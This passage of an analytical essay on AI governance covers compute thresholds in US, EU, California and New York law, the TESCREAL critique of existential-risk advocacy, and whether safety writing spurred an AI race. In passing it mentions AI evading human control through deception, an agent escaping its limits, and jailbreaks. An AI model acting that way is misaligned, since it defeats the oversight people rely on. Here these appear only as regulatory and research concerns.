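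The wording is better evidence of a connection. Anderljung and colleagues' examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes, covers weapons made by non-experts, then hacking, then "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Two groups are unlikely to have written such similar final phrases independently, though both could have drawn on a third text. Anderljung and colleagues revised their paper in November 2023, just after the order, so the July original should be used to determine which text had the phrase first.

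RAND, whose staff helped to draft the order, had recommended a reporting duty of this kind. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had written a 2020 paper at CSET that described data, algorithms and computing power as the "AI triad". These facts don't show who chose 10²⁶ or whether that person had read *Frontier AI Regulation*. There is good evidence that this circle influenced the order, but it is an inference that the paper led to the 10²⁶ figure.

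The order adopted only part of the proposal. It required reports but did not create licences or give officials the power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler explain that the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. Under the Act's timetable, these duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

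The threshold is a presumption, so the Commission can also classify a model on other grounds. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the Act allows the Commission to use indicators and benchmarks. A developer therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the duties by staying just under the threshold.

The link to the research is less clear for the European rule than in the American case. Negotiators settled the rule in December 2023, a few weeks after Biden's order, so they may have taken the method from Washington, but they set a different number. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticizes these policies for not explaining why they use 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other figure. The lack of explanation also makes the laws' origins hard to trace, because a stated reason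 might have cited a source.

### California and New York

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, two figures that appear together in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The bill also addressed further training, a concern raised in that paper. A model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have counted as a new model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. SB 1047 came closer than Biden's order to the full proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation* because it would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

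The movement's link to the bill is a matter of public record, since one of the sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

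A year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ figure. The bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three organisations as the bill's sources, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the Secure AI Project, had earlier run the FTX Future Fund. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but they don't need permission to release a model.

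Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

| Law | Threshold in operations | Main duties | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
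| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological models) | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutdown, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force |
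| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the thresholds stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

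### Does more computation mean more danger?

Sara Hooker led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere when she wrote her critique. She was also a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had 24 authors and stated that authorship did not imply agreement with all of it. She concluded that thresholds in their present form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes fast.

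Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But training computation depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. By their developers' figures, Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. Falcon therefore used only about five times as much computation, although it is about 22 times larger. The comparison still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly, since Falcon used more computation and performed worse.

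Better algorithms are a more serious problem. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling computation every nine months. If that rate had held since Biden's order, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would need about 6 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold.

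Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run by letting it use more computation on each answer, which the thresholds do not count. They can also use a large model to train a smaller one, which may be nearly as capable while staying below the thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses both methods and adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training.

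Hooker would replace the fixed computation threshold with one that changes each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine computation with other measures in an index of risk. A moving threshold would keep the rule up to date, but developers could no longer be certain before training whether the rule applied to their model. It would also cover some models every year, even if all of that year's models were harmless.

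Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They say that more computation tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. Each link is imperfect, so computation is "only a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine what precautions the developer must take. They compare it with the EU's rule that online platforms with 45 million users must assess their risks, even though the number of users doesn't measure harm.

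Heim and Koessler argue that no alternative to training computation works as well at this first stage. A regulator cannot test a model's abilities before it exists. A developer might deliberately score badly on a benchmark, but cutting computation to stay under a threshold generally makes the model worse. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training computation. Heim and Koessler also think that most AI rules should not depend on computation. A biased hiring system, for example, can do harm at any size, so they think the law should regulate its use.

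This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, because their developers only have to do some testing and paperwork. It is less convincing about dangerous models that fall below the threshold, since they never reach the second filter. The EU can still designate such a model, but California's lawmakers had no similar remedy. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

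Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computation used in pre-training, the first and largest stage, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning after pre-training. The approach in the AI Act's preamble, counting the total across all stages before release, now looks like the better rule. Heim and Koessler had warned that computation would become a worse guide if pre-training mattered less.

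In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified test of hacking ability, rather than a count of operations, to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that companies may then let the government examine these models for 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The test measures one danger more directly than a count of operations can. But it can only be run once a model exists, outsiders cannot check a classified standard, and a company that expects an unwelcome result can decline to take part.

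## Whether attention to existential risk crowded out present harms

Some AI ethics researchers argue that warnings about extinction drew attention, money and legislation away from people AI already harms, and that this benefited the companies building the technology. A compute threshold, for example, does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program.

### The TESCREAL critique

The best-known version of this charge comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Their 2024 paper appeared in the same special issue as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the Truthdig discussion *What's Behind the Race to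 Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said they needed the acronym because the same people kept appearing under several labels. The main example was Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s and helped found longtermism.

Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL ideologies to early twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters developed transhumanism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build artificial general intelligence.

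Gebru and Torres's practical argument, as summarised by Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, has more to do with diversion. They consider systems that are supposed to do everything unsafe from the start because nobody can design adequate tests for them. Building these systems also uses enormous resources, and the damage falls hardest on marginalised groups. By presenting AGI as a safety problem, companies can describe themselves as protectors of humanity while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability".

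Concern about existential risk could crowd out attention to present harms even if everyone involved was sincere. If the survival of the species outweighs everything else, any harm that spares the species will look small. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro 2026) quotes two prominent people who reasoned this way. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

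Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the TESCREAL label explains anything. It covers both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to stop it, and Torres accepts that the two groups disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. The history of eugenics may matter for judging the movement's values, but it can't show that a researcher lost a grant or that a government dropped a law. The charge that existential risk crowded out present harms has to be split into separate claims about public concern, about researchers and money, and about policy, because any of them could be true without the others.

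### What the public worries about

Some experts worried before ChatGPT that attention to existential risk was crowding out present harms. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that the wonderful stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

If stories about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, reading them should reduce concern about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, a second read five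 about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Across the experiments, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not make them rate it as less capable of causing immediate harm. Ratings of immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. People also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

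One result does fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger, and its participants rated every statement instead of one from each category. The difference there was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so chance alone could have produced a few odd results.

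The experiments measure how a few headlines affect people who answer questions straight away. They can't measure the effect of years of coverage, and by 2024 the control group had already lived through the previous year's publicity. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. Participants did rank risks as well, which is closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction uses the ratings. The results are still good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that talk of extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs.

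### Where researchers and money went

Gebru's complaint is more about her profession than about the public. In the Truthdig discussion, she recalled that people who worried about superintelligence used to be on the fringe of AI research, and that many in the field laughed at Elon Musk's warnings. Within a few years, she said, effective altruists were at the forefront of funding, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. She cited Anthropic, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars from them.

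Three studies of publications have measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are. They sorted papers differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations between researchers in AI safety and ethics stayed within one of the two fields. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed papers with only safety terms as safety, papers with only ethics terms as ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. The collaboration figure covers the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

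This figure probably doesn't reflect a large middle group. More than half of those authors, 2,328, had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own camp. These percentages give an overall share of exactly 83.1 per cent if every collaboration joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. For every 100 collaborations between the camps, there would be 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, would be within a camp. The calculation therefore seems either to have left out the authors with mixed records or to have assigned them to a camp.

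Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so the divide explains little of this concentration. A better sign of separation, though a modest one, is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random.

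In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted 3,555 papers into ethics and safety by source. The 1,775 ethics papers are the proceedings of the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection, extended with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of all the papers, 95.4 per cent scored below 3 on both scales and were counted as disengaged.

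Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't be used to tell refusal from simply not mentioning the other field. A paper on fairer loan decisions, for example, may have no reason to discuss superintelligence. Outright rejection of the other field's framing was rare, at 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40 per cent of the safety papers referred to the other field, but most of these still counted as disengaged because the reference was brief. It is also hard to know whether 95.4 per cent is unusual without the same measurement for other pairs of neighbouring fields.

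Silva's *Whose Safety?* offers the best evidence on diversion because it follows both fields over time. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and found 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety. Ethics covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety covered aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, a narrow definition taken from companies' safety frameworks and the field's own agendas. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213 over the same period, and its share stayed between about 5 and 7 per cent.

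The share of ethics papers did not fall across the ten conferences, as it should have if safety had drawn large numbers of researchers out of ethics. It did fall, to 4.2 per cent, at the seven that specialise in machine learning and language processing. Ethics might also have grown faster without competition from safety.

The growth of safety research is also not clear evidence of Bostrom's influence. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are about how models work internally, how to attack them to find faults, or how to train them to behave as intended. All of this is useful for products companies already sell. Only 28 papers are mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

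Silva's evidence is stronger on what safety research leaves out. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions assign most research on social bias to ethics, and therefore recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others found that measures meant to make models safer, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English.

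Two fields can be separate without one having taken people or money from the other. Work on existential risk diverted resources only if particular researchers or grants would have gone to AI ethics had nobody written about superintelligence. Evidence of this would include researchers who changed subject, or donors who considered ethics and chose safety instead, but none of the three studies looked for such cases.

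The known facts about the donors give little support to the claim of crowding out. Open Philanthropy, the largest, came to the subject through effective altruism, and there is little reason to think it would otherwise have funded research on biased algorithms. At least one grant to FHI's governance centre fits the critics' account better, because it came from a fund concerned largely with AI's present effects.

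Concentrated wealth could also harm ethics research without reducing its funding. Hendrix reports that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. If they are right, researchers might avoid certain questions even while keeping their grants. Counting published papers would not reveal this, because the count leaves out papers that researchers chose not to write.

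### What laws and summits cover

In 2023 *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with actual risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, observes that discussion of existential risk from AI had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. If that discussion displaced attention to present harms there, the main official texts from then on should contain little about bias, privacy or work.

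| Text | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Bias, fairness, privacy | "Catastrophic" harm from the most capable models |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Civil rights, workers, privacy, fraud | Reports on the largest models, including tests for help with weapons and loss of control |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Bans on practices such as social scoring, and duties for AI used in hiring, credit, schools and policing | Duties for models with "systemic risk" |
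| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Access to AI, jobs, energy use, concentrated markets | None named |
| California SB 53, 2025 | None directly | Duties for developers of the largest models |

The Bletchley Declaration, Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act all cover both catastrophic risks and present harms. The AI Act began with present harms, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models later. The Paris statement barely addresses catastrophic risks. Only California's SB 53 is confined to them, and the state has other laws on AI.

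The texts therefore don't support the claim that catastrophic risk replaced present harms in policy. But a list of topics can't show how much effort officials put into each one, or what else they might have done with their time.

The critics have a better case in Britain, where the renamed AI Security Institute, a public body with money and technical staff, set aside work on bias. But it did so to focus on crime and national security, not extinction. Strategic writing may have helped create the institute without being responsible for this decision.

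Companies' own rules also support the critics' argument. Silva reports that leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a model becomes capable enough in one of these areas, the company must add safeguards. Most have no equivalent trigger for a model that treats Black users worse in housing or employment, though Silva names NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. Discrimination law may still apply to these companies' products, but in these frameworks the concern with catastrophe determines when a company has promised to act.

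When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he removed both its civil rights provisions, which addressed present harms, and its reporting duties, which addressed risks from advanced AI.

### Testing the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from articles and interviews. On their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

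- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate public debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- Companies frame the discussion around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposals on future AI.

A second premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

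They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. Executives do have a prominent voice, but executives in many industries have had one because they have money and power, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. As for politicians, in 2024 Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

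Other parts of the reply are weaker. Swoboda and colleagues cite a complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that restrictive agreements kept staff from warning regulators about risks. They take this as a sign that the company was suppressing discussion of all harms rather than using existential risk as a distraction. But a company could do both by publicly warning of distant dangers while discouraging staff from reporting present ones. Newsom's veto shows that the bill failed, but it doesn't show that the bill took no time from other bills. Much of their evidence that present harms kept their share of attention comes from one 2023 article, which used search trends and the continued funding of ethics organisations. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute.

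Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". That is fair, but the claim may still be true. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, removing bias from training data might help people now but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Their reconstruction also leaves out part of Gebru and Torres's case. A company could use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for its products even while overall attention to present harms was growing. Evidence about bills and search trends doesn't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to compare what companies say about safety with how they respond to people their products have harmed.

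### Shared remedies and attempts at a bridge

Another reply is that the two concerns often call for the same remedies. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that regulating current harms may also reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. An outside auditor with access to a model could test it for racial bias and for help with biological weapons. Mandatory accident reports could reveal both a faulty medical system and an agent that escaped its limits. In their sample of papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concern in both fields about opaque models, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance.

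Gebru and Torres argue that no set of tests can cover a system with no defined use, so developers should build narrower systems for specific purposes. Better audits of general-purpose systems would not satisfy them, because they want to stop attempts to build AGI, and auditing such an attempt would take it for granted.

Silva raises a different objection, that the effect of a shared remedy depends on who defines harm. About 94 per cent of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, while about 1 per cent use data from participants and 0.4 per cent use audits. An inspection based on automated measurements might test whether a model can answer questions about viruses but miss its effects on patients after a hospital installs it. Silva warns against reading the findings as a reason to absorb research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

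This is good reason to doubt that shared remedies will appear automatically, but it does not show that they are impossible. A law can require auditors to look for both kinds of harm and to speak to the people affected. But the rules for each kind would need different triggers, even if the same inspectors applied them.

Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and AI ethics to share benchmarks, conferences and methods. A shared benchmark might test both whether a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and whether it treats different groups fairly. They also want technical and social scientists to write papers together and review each other's work. Tools that safety researchers developed to study the inside of a model could help ethics researchers audit it, and methods for consulting the public could help safety researchers decide whose values a system should follow.

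Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a more cautious proposal, "critical bridging", in which researchers work together on shared problems and state openly where they disagree. They do not ask the two communities to merge or adopt the same philosophy, partly because separate groups can explore different ideas without having to compromise.

Of the 59 papers that already engaged with both fields, about 31 per cent discussed moral reasoning as a way to reduce risk, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 addressed robustness against attacks, although 20 per cent of the disengaged papers did. A benchmark that combined fairness with resistance to jailbreaks would therefore require the two fields to cooperate on a subject where they have hardly begun to do so.

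## Whether strategic writing encouraged the race it warned about

If superintelligence could let its owner dominate the world, people have a reason to be careful with it, but they also have a reason to build it first. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial argued that talk of an AI doomsday feeds a race among nations and attracts investment to technology companies. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can warn about existential risk without describing AI as an all-powerful machine that firms and nations must have at any cost. Their reply holds for warnings about AI and biological weapons, but less so for Bostrom's book, in which the first project to succeed may end up ruling everyone else. The charge is easiest to test on people who started companies or made policy after encountering Bostrom's argument.

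### The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Sandberg describes the company as newly founded when Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, so the draft of *Superintelligence* that circulated there cannot have inspired DeepMind's founders to start it. Older writing on the subject had reached the company through Legg. His 2008 doctoral thesis was titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, and in a 2011 LessWrong interview he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century.

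The same circle helped DeepMind raise money. In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute, and used the trip to meet Peter Thiel. Thiel's firm became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Jaan Tallinn also invested. Thiel and Tallinn were already funding research on the dangers of AI.

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic who wanted companies like his to stop, but others have given similar accounts of Yudkowsky's role in DeepMind's funding.

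The evidence about OpenAI is better because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Vinge had made the same argument against bans, and Altman used it as a reason to build AI. Altman and Musk had both publicly recommended *Superintelligence* within the previous year.

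In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander criticising OpenAI's openness. Sutskever accepted that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous developer. He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the technology came closer. In September 2017 he and Greg Brockman, another founder, reminded Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that Musk's terms could make him the dictator. These arguments only make sense if one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

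The founders wrote these emails privately to one another, which makes them more trustworthy than later interviews, but the two sides in a lawsuit selected them. The emails also show ordinary ambition. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars and were quarrelling over who would control the company that raised the money.

The argument also served as a sales pitch. According to a *New Yorker* report repeated in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was only a way to sell OpenAI.

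### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different reason for entering the field in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he started out as a biologist and joined AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up medical research. He soon began to worry about the risks and questioned whether to work on AI at all. He concluded that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology, so careful people should be among the builders.

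He and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round and Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, so people who feared advanced AI had again helped fund a new company that builds it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others copy its precautions. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Only Amodei's word supports this story, but rivals have also followed Anthropic publicly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December,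 and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's example is not the only possible cause, because the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit.

Competition can also weaken such promises. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Armstrong's race model predicts this behaviour, because the leader in the model takes only as much care as its lead allows.

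In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has to build systems about as powerful as its rivals' to influence their precautions, which gives those rivals a reason to go faster. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. It came close to doing so in the summer of 2022, when it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

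Safety research has also sped up the technology directly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Amodei and Legg, published a way to train a system from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better, because they wanted to give machines goals that nobody could write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a text-predicting model into ChatGPT, a product that followed instructions and attracted enormous investment. It also made the model easier to control, so it is hard to say whether the method made the world safer or more dangerous.

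Writing on superintelligence thus helped motivate these companies' founders and attract some of their early money and staff, but it did not produce the technology. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation, and Google and Meta had commercial reasons to pursue AI regardless of what Bostrom wrote. The writing most likely caused powerful systems to arrive somewhat earlier, and from companies that took more precautions than their rivals would otherwise have taken, though nobody has measured either effect.

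### Do warnings protect the largest companies?

Some critics think large companies warn of catastrophe so that governments will impose rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Economists call this regulatory capture. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license the most powerful models. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta released its models for anyone to download and licensing might have stopped that.

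The companies' lobbying over bills mostly counts against the theory that they hoped to profit from strict safety rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, although its cost threshold spared small firms. Anthropic asked for changes, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Opponents outside the large laboratories did claim to speak for small companies, but Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the same firm and OpenAI's Brockman launched a political fund, which raised over $100 million to support candidates who were "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposed strict safety rules.

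This answer is strong for safety testing but weaker for rules that directly restrain competitors. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei backs limits on China's access to chips and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a leading model's answers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists both among his conditions for slowing down. These measures may be wise, but they would also protect Anthropic's position. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a statement in which Anthropic asked for a "crack down on industrial-scale distillation" but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone may download and run.

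It is hard to infer a motive from a warning that is also good publicity. Quartz read an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, as both a threat assessment and "a positioning statement". Amodei himself writes that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype or regulatory capture. A company's reasons for supporting a proposed rule don't affect whether the rule would reduce a danger, so lawmakers can judge it on its merits, though they should still ask who would have to pay for it.

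### Early warnings about talk of a race

The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. People connected to FHI were among the first to warn against describing this competition as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric, of a real race and of somebody winning it. Rhetoric alone can do harm by making countries suspicious of one another when they need to discuss safety. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners and may increase the risk of war. Victory could leave one group with far too much power, even if its technology worked perfectly. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation instead. Their paper shared the best paper award at the first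 AIES conference.

The following month FHI published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, by Jeffrey Ding, a researcher in its governance programme. Ding read Chinese policy documents that few Western analysts had used. He compared China and the United States on chips, data, research and commercial AI, and combined the results in an index on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in access to data. He also disputed the idea that Beijing directed everything, and showed that Chinese researchers and companies were already discussing safety and ethics. The index depends on how Ding chose and weighted its parts, but the report gave people in Washington who feared imminent defeat a reason to look more closely.

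CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that each country had less to fear from falling behind than from everyone deploying unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race. A CSET study of how the press frames AI warned that great powers may neglect safety and find it harder to cooperate if they think they are in an arms race.

### From FHI's vocabulary to export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces much of the work to people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office, including Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny, a former member of FHI, had also served on a national AI commission led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. CSET had therefore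 helped prepare one of the most confrontational measures in AI policy while its own researchers warned about arms races.

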